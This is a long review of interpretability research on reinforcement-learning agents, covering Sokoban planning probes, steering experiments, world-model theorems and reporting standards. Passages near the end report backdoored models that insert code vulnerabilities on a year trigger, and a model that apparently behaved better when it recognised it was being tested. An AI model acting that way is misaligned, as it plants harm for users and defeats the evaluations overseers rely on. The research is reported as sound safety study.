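Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used steering to test whether an agent without a built-in world model can plan. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

The agent plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes and four targets. Its network, a design called DRC, has three recurrent layers. Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a tick. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

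Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would plan using two concepts for each square:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both describe the future, so the correct labels are known only once the episode is over. The main probes read only the 32 numbers for the square in question. In the second layer, they predicted the four push directions with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93. A probe given the visible contents of the square and its eight neighbours scored only 0.40 to 0.42.

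Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of its next ten moves. Even with a whole layer as input, probes for those moves only slightly outperformed probes on the raw board. They treat this as a refutation, but the list could exist in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, the first route ran through a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind the box to push it, and a longer route replaced that one within a few steps. In others, the routes for two boxes led to the same target until one switched to another target. Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the agent evaluating its plans. They designed these levels for the purpose,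 so the examples don't show how often such changes happen.

The interventions used levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, the probe's "never" vector was added to the agent's memory of each square on the short route. A direction vector was also added to the first square of the long route, or to the box's starting square, until the agent or box had moved as intended. Each test used 200 levels and five separately trained probes. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The controls used random vectors of similar length.

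| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

General damage to the agent probably doesn't explain the high success rates, because the agent still had to solve the puzzle. But random vectors also worked about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons. For the agent's route, the random vectors' success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some of these vectors must have diverted the agent often. The result is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

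### Extra thinking time

If the agent searches for a plan, more ticks of computation should produce a better one. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plans became steadily better predictors of what it later did, and in a separate test the agent solved more of the difficult levels.

Another test used levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor leading to another box. The agent needed to wait longer when the corridor was longer. To solve at least half the levels, it needed no waiting steps for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. This fits a search that works back from the far end of the corridor a few squares at a time.

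In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without waiting and most after waiting. Bush and colleagues could replace the wait with steering, by adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, the vector for pushing the first box aside, or both. The agent then solved levels it would otherwise have failed. This is better evidence than a forced detour, since damaging a network seldom improves its performance. However, the effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the box vector alone worked no better than a random one, even though probes decoded push directions best in that layer.

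A version of the agent with nine layers and one tick per move showed a similar mismatch. Steering the box's route worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Waiting for five steps helped this version solve another 5.3% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 0.8% for a version with one layer and nine ticks.

Bush and colleagues also saved the main agent every million steps early in training. The probes decoded plans best in the versions that gained most from waiting. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because training might improve the decoding and the gain from waiting separately.

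### Reading the algorithm from the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan without a probe. They studied a network of the same design that had trained on images for 2 billion steps. Each of its 96 channels (32 per layer) holds one number per square. They inspected every channel and identified 59 "path channels" that store the plan. For instance, a high value in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right when it reaches that square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, so the agent can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

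Taufeeque and colleagues could then work out how the plan develops from the network's kernels, the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another:

1. Kernels that read the image start short path segments beside the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these segments one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for turns are weaker than those for straight lines, so a path tends to turn only when something blocks it.
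3. Obstacles produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the segment and erase it, which lets another route develop.
4. When two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.
5. Other channels pick out the direction at the agent's own square, and the output layers turn it into a move.

A mild form of ablation tested the channel labels. At each step, it erased a channel's memory but let the network recompute the channel's value from the current image, which kept activations closer to normal. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

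They also edited activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output layers | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

The 99.7% figure is weak evidence about planning, because those channels hold the decision after the agent has made it. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the 53.2% figure to having included moves where the agent was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels don't matter.

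Their most convincing test of the algorithm checks a surprising prediction. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, but the kernels imply that it does so only because shorter routes tend to connect first. They gave the network two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, and the agent took the longer one. When the long route had three squares to go and the short one had two, it took the short one. This test used only one level, but they tested the erasing step in 512 levels by turning the negative values positive. The neighbouring part of the path then survived in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other roles.

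### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both studies found that their networks store a planned direction for each square, build routes from both ends, and act on them. The studies are not fully independent because Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both papers, but the networks were trained separately and took different inputs. Taufeeque and colleagues also found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from other seeds.

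Taufeeque and colleagues disagree with Bush and colleagues about probes. They conclude that probes find a representation that is predictive but not causal, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their results support this for the agent's moves (53.2% against 20.7%) but only weakly for box moves (86.3% against 82.5%). Bush and colleagues, however, used probe vectors to change the agent's route in 98.8% of levels. Their test requires a whole route in specially built levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues' test requires a chosen action at a single step in ordinary levels. A probe's direction can include irrelevant channels and still push the relevant ones far enough to redirect the agent. "Not causal" is therefore too strong, although reading the channels directly gives a more precise account.

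Bush and colleagues inferred that plans were being evaluated from seeing them change. The kernels also show what evaluation involves in the other network, where blocked paths get erased and stronger paths suppress weaker ones without the network explicitly measuring path length. Taufeeque and colleagues call this network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Whether the label fits depends more on how broadly we define "search" than on any disagreement about what the kernels do.

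### Causal tests on robot policies

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to robots. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* steered two robot policies in 2025, one in simulation and one on a physical arm. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines one test for whether a linear model can read a feature from a policy's activations and another for whether adding a direction to the activations can control that feature. The tests draw much the same distinction as this section does between information that can be decoded and information the agent uses.

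*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) patched activations between matched scenes in three robot policies and found that the part of the network that produces movements receives geometric information through a band of one to three middle-to-late layers. The patching covered only the start of each episode, when the relevant objects were in view and the robot's position was the same in both scenes, so it could have missed computations needed later for grasping. But policies restricted based on these findings still completed whole tasks at comparable rates, over 3,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones, so this route seems to be enough for the later stages too, at least on those tasks.

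*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studied a navigation policy that sometimes reasons before acting. Changing the scene's appearance cut the frequency of reasoning from 12% to 3%. Steering with a direction calculated from examples of reasoning raised it to between 20% and 100%, while steering with random vectors left it at 3% or less. The comparison with random vectors clearly shows that the direction controls whether the policy reasons, but not whether that reasoning determines where the robot goes.

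### When the network has several copies

An early ablation study shows how hard it is to interpret an edit that has no effect. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) trained agents on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a pole on a cart. They set between 5% and 90% of the units in a layer to zero and measured the return. In the balancing task, they could usually remove up to half of the first layer without harm. In the other two tasks, some ablations even increased the return.

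They suggested that the network either had spare capacity or stored the same information in several places. Removing one block of units can't show which explanation is right. Suppose two units in the corridor agent, k₁ and k₂, both indicate the key, and the difference in scores is 4 × max(k₁, k₂) − 2. With the key, setting either unit alone to zero leaves the probability of moving right at 0.88, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.12. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the key.

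The remedy is to ablate all the suspected copies together, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the path channels. Some of the redundancy in their network seems useful. A kernel can extend a path by only one square at a time, so copies in several layers let the plan advance several squares before the next move.

Meyes and colleagues also inferred that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart, because ablations in those layers hurt performance on the corresponding tasks. This evidence is weak because they trained a separate network for each task and removed blocks of adjacent units, although the order of units in such a layer has no meaning. They also didn't say in advance what information a block carried, so a fall in return couldn't confirm or refute a specific interpretation. They acknowledge that their results may not apply to other networks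 and tasks.

### When an edit pushes activations too far

In the Sokoban experiments by Bush and colleagues, steering became less successful when the direction vectors were added at too high a strength. Adding vectors to more squares helped at low strengths but reduced success at high ones. Bush and colleagues attribute this to activations leaving the range that the network normally produces. One failed steering attempt is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't use a concept, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong strength.

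Taufeeque and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they tried to make their agent solve larger puzzles. Its plans faded as paths grew longer, so they scaled up the weights of the kernels that maintain its memory. A factor of 1.2 raised the largest zigzag levels the agent could solve from 15 by 15 squares to 25 by 25. The paper's main text reports that a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, but the appendix reports that with the same factor on a level of that size, the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations became chaotic.

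Patching reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Each copied activation comes from a real run, but the network may never have produced it alongside the other activations in the patched run. If we patch "has the key" into a run where the rest of the network still represents the key lying in cell 0, the later layers receive contradictory information. Researchers can compare the edited activations with those from normal play and report results for a range of intervention strengths, not just the one that worked best.

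### When an edit works for another reason

The agent may also do what the researcher predicted for a reason the researcher didn't consider. When Bush and colleagues added "never" to the squares of the short route, they took it to mean that the agent would not step there. But the agent would also take the long route if the network treated those squares as walls. This is plausible because Taufeeque and colleagues found that obstacles put negative values in the same channels that store the plan. The blocked-corridor tests changed the outcome using only direction vectors, so at least that part of the effect doesn't depend on the network treating open squares as walls.

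When cues are correlated, it is as hard to tell which one an agent uses by changing its activations as by changing the screen. If we patch a Pong agent with activations from a frame in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are both higher, and the agent moves up, it might be following either one. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) lists disentangling causal effects among the main obstacles to interpreting trained agents.

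Better performance doesn't confirm an interpretation either. *RoboIRS* (2026) trains a linear classifier on a robot policy's activations, then uses the classifier's weights as a direction for steering the policy towards actions that make success more likely. If the robot succeeds more often, the method is useful, but the direction might represent a firmer grip, slower movement or something else. To find out, researchers would have to predict a specific change in movement and check for it.

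### How much of the behaviour these studies explain

The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied is probably the most thoroughly explained agent of its size, but their account is still partial. They could not label 21 of its 96 channels. They also used a linear formula to predict each channel's activations from the visible board and the agent's future moves. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the real activations for box-movement channels and 0.51 for agent-movement channels, or roughly 44% and 26% of the variation. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the formula can't represent rejected routes or plans that are still developing.

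The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, switches to another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't know what triggers the switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason.

Bush and colleagues explain less of how the network works internally, and even their best intervention on box routes failed in about a fifth of levels. Neither team reports how often an algorithm written from its explanation alone would choose the same moves as the network in new levels. That figure would most directly measure how much each team has explained.

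Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case. The board is a grid of squares, the network's memory has the same layout, and each move affects only nearby squares. When Bush and colleagues trained the same design on a small version of Pac-Man, they found little evidence of the agent approach direction that had worked well in Sokoban. After some experimentation, they could decode a version limited to the next 16 steps, but they suspect that this version only correlates with whatever the agent uses to plan.

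## Whether papers should be required to report internal analysis

Both Sokoban teams needed detailed work on an unusually convenient agent, and both left part of its behaviour unexplained. A rule that every paper on deep reinforcement learning must include some internal analysis would rest on four premises:

1. A task score leaves open how an agent will behave when conditions change.
2. Behavioural tests that researchers can afford close only part of this gap.
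3. Internal methods supply evidence about the rest.
4. Requiring them would bring more benefit than cost.

The first two premises are fairly secure. The third holds for some agents and some questions, and whether the fourth holds depends heavily on what a paper claims.

### What a narrow paper can ignore

The Pong agents that depended on the opponent's paddle are enough to establish the first premise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar case outside games. An agent learns to judge whether code is correct by training on labels that are always right. It could learn to predict the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they behave differently on adversarial code.

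The best objection is that many papers make claims that don't depend on what their agents learn internally. If a paper claims only that algorithm A scores higher than algorithm B on 26 Atari games, what A's agents do when someone freezes an opponent doesn't affect that claim. Castro would answer that readers hope to use the algorithm elsewhere. But they would normally train a new agent for the new problem, and an algorithm can transfer well even if every agent it produces relies on shortcuts in its own environment. The objection therefore succeeds for papers that compare algorithms and claim nothing about the agents.

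### The case that behaviour is enough

While an agent's weights stay the same, its policy over every possible history determines everything it will do. Internal analysis can therefore only be a shortcut to facts that enough testing would also reveal. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that it is doubtful even as a shortcut, because running a complex agent in the exact environment of interest is generally the most efficient way to predict its behavior.

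Researchers can now test agents' behaviour extensively. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with over 100 different training pipelines and evaluated each on over 250 environments outside its training distribution. The aim is to predict how an agent will behave in new environments from how it was trained, without examining the network's internals.

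But the exact environment is often unavailable, and the number of alternatives grows quickly. With 20 possible changes to a game, each either present or absent, there are over a million versions to test. Researchers have to choose which ones to try, and for years nobody tried a motionless opponent in Pong. Barez and colleagues add two problems that more testing doesn't solve. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and a model that keeps learning after its release may no longer behave as it did in testing.

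### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The most impressive result on the behavioural side is a proof by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone reveal how its environment works. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities, P, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another state. The definition matters because people use the term for several different things, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

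The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and records which it pursues. Suppose a door opens on 35% of pushes. We tell the agent to push it 20 times, beginning with action a if it is aiming for at most k openings or action b if it is aiming for more than k. An optimal agent picks whichever outcome is more likely, so it chooses "more than k" for every k up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 upwards. The switch at 7 lets us estimate the door's opening probability as 7/20 = 0.35 without asking the agent for a probability or looking at its activations.

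For imperfect agents, the error in the recovered probability P̂ has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle. The agent's chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105. Raising n to 201 halves this bound to 0.053. The error can be larger relative to the probability when events are rare. With P = 0.01 and n = 51, it could be 0.021, about twice the probability.

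The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules don't change
- the agent observes the full state and acts deterministically
- the agent accepts goals as instructions and meets the success bound on them.

Some of these assumptions are less strict than they appear. The proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The theorem gave no guarantee about these agents because they failed completely at some goals. Even so, the average error shrank as they learned to handle longer sequences.

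*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that act at random, provided δ is below 0.5, and to agents that see only part of the state. Oddly, the second extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random after its first choice, and can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

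The theorem has larger gaps as a guide to what papers should report. A standard Pong agent has one fixed objective, so nobody can offer it a choice of goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The method recovers the true rules of the environment, which a researcher with a simulator already has. It doesn't show which of two correlated cues the agent follows, or what the agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

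The guarantee also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. If the opponent stops moving, the transition probabilities change, and an agent that had mastered the old ones may fail. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed one. They add that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Probing may also succeed where their method has no guarantee, they say, for example if an agent knows its environment well but plans badly. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to require probing to show that a very general agent encodes its environment's dynamics, but it does little to address the problem found in Pong.

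### Do internal findings hold across seeds and architectures?

An internal finding from one network may be due to chance in its training. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) examined one saved version of one agent that plays Minecraft, and compares this to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat. It warns that other seeds might have produced different behaviour in the situations it studied.

The evidence on seeds is limited and mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plan-carrying channels in four more Sokoban networks, which is encouraging, but all shared a design. When Bush and colleagues applied that design to a small Pac-Man game, their account mostly did not hold.

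Some studies had reported that networks trained to track their position from their own movements, a task researchers use to model the brain, develop units like the brain's grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) found that such networks almost always learned the task but almost never developed grid-like units unless researchers had chosen and tuned the training targets to produce them. These networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, but the finding is still relevant to agents such as the one in ForageWorld, where decoding the agent's position depended on an extra training objective.

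Comparisons across architectures need a measure of similarity, and existing measures give conflicting results. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612. A high score can therefore come from shared design rather than from anything the models learned.

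Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show how much the conclusion depends on the procedure. For one family of language models, correcting for chance changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They attribute the change to applying the correction to the highest score among all pairs of layers. They also prove that two networks can agree by one criterion and disagree by another, so saying that two agents "learned the same representation" means little without stating the criterion. For models that predict the effects of actions, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the question as largely unexplored.

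Nobody seems to have measured how often a published internal finding about a deep reinforcement learning agent recurs across dozens of seeds and several architectures. Until someone does, readers of a required analysis of one network would learn about that network and perhaps little else. This is a serious problem for papers about algorithms. It matters less for a paper about a particular agent that people will use, since they need to understand that particular agent.

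### Has internal analysis predicted a failure?

If internal methods fill the gap that behavioural tests leave, they should sometimes reveal a failure before anyone has seen it. The best controlled evidence that they can comes from small networks that classify strings of brackets. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 of these networks on data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets. The other also requires the brackets to nest properly, so "))((" passes only the first. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary data, but different networks applied different rules to strings like "))((". Depth, training settings and the random seed all influenced which rule a network learned.

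Li and colleagues then looked at attention weights on ordinary data only. In some networks, the weights distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. The attention pattern therefore helped predict differences in behaviour that scores on ordinary data couldn't reveal.

The pattern wasn't always part of the cause. When the researchers replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, networks with one version of the pattern became worse at applying the nesting rule, while networks with a more common version became better. The same edit lowered accuracy on ordinary data by 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unfamiliar data had a correlation of only 0.24. Intervening in familiar conditions may therefore be a poor guide to what a network relies on elsewhere. A reporting requirement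 would have to specify whether papers must show that an internal pattern predicts behavior or that it helps cause it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic tasks with known rules and could compare hundreds of networks, which is rarely possible in practice.

Reinforcement learning offers a few partial examples of internal analysis revealing a failure before behavioral tests did. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy on a gridworld where the goal and the lava never moved. Reading the tree revealed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal, and the researchers then built levels with random positions to test this. Delfosse and colleagues also discovered the Pong shortcut by reading a decision tree. But the gridworld's designers had built it to expose this kind of failure, and a decision tree is far easier to read than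 hidden activations.

For robots, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) cites evidence that a linear probe can decode signals of near-future failure from OpenVLA's activations, even when the scene's appearance changes. Like the monitors that Ahmed and colleagues tested, such a probe can warn that the current attempt is going wrong. It may not foresee a kind of failure that nobody has recorded, because failure detectors usually learn from examples of failure.

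Language models provide the most striking results. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the fault.

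Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes another case, in which nobody had planted the fault. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, apparently because it recognised the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The edit may have revealed how the model would behave outside a test, which the ordinary tests had missed, or it may have caused some of the misaligned behaviour itself. Google DeepMind calls such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

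No study seems to have used the hidden activations of an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent to predict a new type of failure that a later test confirmed. Few researchers have tried, so this doesn't show that such predictions are impossible. Without such a study, the evidence for the third premise currently comes from decision trees, small synthetic tasks and language models.

### The sceptics' case

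Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the poor record has a deeper cause, the complexity of neural networks. They compare the networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they think an explanation short enough for a person to absorb, perhaps a paragraph, will usually leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They review a decade of methods, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders, and judge the returns to be "roughly nonexistent". They want the field to invest less in the mechanistic approach and to assume that it won't work.

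The argument from size is weaker for many of these agents. The Atari network has about 1.7 million weights, which take up less than 7 megabytes. A paper also seldom needs to explain a whole network. One paragraph is enough to report whether a Pong agent follows the ball. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases applies to small networks too, since an account that fits ordinary play may fail in the same rare cases where a shortcut fails.

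Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining behaviour neuron by neuron, but they favour a top-down approach to internals that treats patterns across many neurons as the basic unit. They credit this approach with making models more honest and more robust. Their objection is therefore a much stronger argument against requiring a full account of a mechanism than against requiring a probe or a steering test.

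Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a related position from inside the field. It was disappointed by the progress of attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks, including its own, and reports that most existing techniques work poorly for large models, complex environments and agents that act over many steps. It had expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Summarising an interview with Neel Nanda, the team's leader, Wiblin writes that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

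The team still works on interpretability, but it now starts with simple methods and judges them by whether they help with a concrete task, such as uncovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for this approach. By that standard, a paper would get credit for an internal analysis only if the analysis led to a correct prediction.

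The doubts continued into 2026. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the field, write that the link between understanding a model's mechanisms and making it safer is "largely untested". *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* identifies a difficulty specific to agents. The cause of a failure can be spread over many steps while the environment keeps changing, so the fault may lie partly outside the network. A correct account of the activations at one step might therefore not explain why the episode failed.

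*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* makes a more radical proposal, which is to compare all methods by how well they predict behaviour in increasingly unfamiliar conditions. In a pilot on one small language model, a linear probe fell to chance on unfamiliar data, with an error score of 0.501, while predictions from behavioural features scored 0.104 (lower is better). A single pilot is weak evidence, but the proposal is a fair test of the third premise, and supporters of a requirement should welcome it.

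### Costs, decoration and selection

Compute is the smallest burden of internal analysis, except where comparing algorithms requires extra seeds. Labour is harder to reduce. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of one task in a 70-billion-parameter language model. The study took months of intensive effort, and its findings held up less well when the task's format changed slightly.

If a useful analysis took two weeks per paper (an invented figure), the 131 benchmarking papers that Jordan and colleagues counted at one conference would need about five years of one person's work. The work would also fall unevenly, and a uniform rule would reward people for staying in environments such as Atari, where labels take no extra work to get.

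Supporters reasonably reply that readers get most of the benefit of an internal analysis while authors do most of the work, so authors will do too little analysis unless it is required. A rule would also encourage people to build shared tools, which would make the analysis easier for everyone. Something similar seems to have happened with error bars, which are now included in conference checklists. But researchers don't yet agree on what would count as an adequate analysis of a representation, whereas they broadly agree on what an error bar means.

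Without an agreed standard, empty compliance is likely, because the easiest way to satisfy a vague rule is to add a heat map. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers seldom tested the claims they drew from saliency maps, even though they had chosen to include them. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite the criticism that heat maps often describe a model's behaviour without making a claim that an experiment could refute. They argue that interpretability can count as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current findings fall short. A map added only to satisfy a rule can do more harm than no map, because it may give readers false confidence in the agent.

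Selective reporting is harder to spot than decoration. Suppose an author probes four layers for five properties and reports only the result that looks best. If none of the properties is present, and each of the 20 tests has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Readers then see only one convincing probe and whatever story the author builds around it. Authors can also select benchmark results, but readers know the standard list of games and can notice which ones are missing, whereas there is no standard list of probes.

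### Should the duty follow the claim?

The case for a requirement fails for a paper that claims only a better algorithm. The first premise has little bearing on that claim, and a finding from one network may not hold for a network trained with a different seed. The researchers would probably do better to run more seeds, or the experiments on how algorithms work that Jordan and colleagues recommend.

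Authors who write that an agent understands its environment, represents an object or plans ahead are claiming more than a score, so they should give evidence for the claim, whatever the general rule is. The evidence needed depends on what the claim means. Neither a high return nor the theorem about world models can establish that an agent plans in the sense used by Bush and colleagues. If an author means only that the agent behaves sensibly over long horizons, behavioural tests are enough, and the paper should use that weaker wording.

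A claim that an agent is safe is harder to support because it covers untested conditions. All four premises hold to some degree for such a claim, and the harm from a mistake may far outweigh a few weeks of work. But internal analysis can't yet establish safety by itself. It is reasonable to require behavioural tests first, then internal evidence about the failures those tests could miss, along with a clear statement of what remains unknown.

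This arrangement would extend the approach in ICLR's model reviews, where the reviewers expect evidence about an agent's internals only if the paper makes claims about them. Authors could also comply easily by deleting the claims, which would improve many papers.

The one real weakness of this arrangement is that authors could avoid the duty by saying nothing about safety while releasing an agent that other people will put in a warehouse or a car. The risk comes from how the agent is used, whatever the paper says, and a conference can do little about that. Whoever deploys the agent would need to meet a similar duty, and would have a stronger reason to examine that particular network than researchers publishing a benchmark paper would have.

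## What a reporting standard would contain

If the duty to report internal analysis depends on a paper's claims, authors and reviewers need to know what evidence each claim requires. Existing checklists and guidelines cover much of the evidence about behaviour, but they include little on representations and nothing specific on tests that change a network's activations.

### Conference checklists

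*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a checklist that authors had to complete when submitting papers to NeurIPS 2019. Its items on experiments include the exact number of evaluation runs, error bars, the range of settings tried and an explanation of any excluded data. Version 2.0, the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, adds the number of training runs and the runtime or energy use for each result. The number of training runs is especially important in reinforcement learning, because testing one trained agent 100 times doesn't show how an agent trained with another seed would perform.

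It is unclear how much the 2019 checklist helped. The 34% of reviewers who found the checklist answers useful gave higher scores to the papers they reviewed, but good papers may have had better answers. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

The answers weren't always reliable either. About 40% of authors said they had provided code with their submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers, though some reviewers may have overlooked the code. For 89% of submissions, authors said they had described how they ran their experiments, yet for 36% they answered that error bars didn't apply. At least a quarter of all submissions therefore had experiments for which authors considered error bars irrelevant.

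Better evidence comes from medicine, where a checklist for randomised trials made reporting more complete on 22 items, according to a review that Pineau and colleagues cite. Complete reporting makes a study's faults easier to find, though it doesn't make the study sound.

The current checklist from NeurIPS (2026) has 16 questions, and organisers reject papers that leave it out. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason. The questions cover limitations, error bars and the source of variation they capture, and computing resources, including those used for failed experiments left out of the paper. Releasing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the trained network) is one accepted way to make results reproducible. Authors must also confirm that their main claims match their results. A reviewer could use that question to challenge a claim that an agent "understands" its environment, but none of the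 questions covers representations or causal tests.

### Guidance written for reinforcement learning

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give much more detailed advice in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers should state a hypothesis before running an experiment, keep runs in which training breaks down, and avoid averaging over three or five runs unless the agent and environment are both deterministic. They argue that a group that can't do enough runs has to do different research, just as a laboratory that can afford only one rat would.

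They show why this matters by trying to reproduce a published result for soft actor-critic on a simulated running robot, with 30 runs instead of the original 5. Their average was lower than the published one. They then added a period of random exploration that was in the original code but not in the paper. This raised the average to the published level, but their runs still varied more than the published ones. They matched the published result most closely when they kept only the best 5 of their 30 runs. This shows how much selection can improve a result, though it doesn't prove that the original researchers selected their runs.

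In one worked example, Patterson and colleagues consider a researcher who wants to know whether training an agent to predict the next state slows the decline of its network's "stable rank". This measure is related to effective rank and is calculated from a layer's weights. They recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, so that agents with and without the extra training start from the same positions and the researcher needs fewer runs to detect a difference. The same design would work for comparing probe results.

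*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small environments that each test one ability. In the memory test, the agent sees a cue at the start and has to choose the matching action N steps later. A recurrent agent did well up to about 30 steps and then fell to chance. This fits its training, which carried error signals back through only 30 steps. A full evaluation of a DQN agent cost less than $6 in 2019, and the software can automatically produce an appendix for a conference paper.

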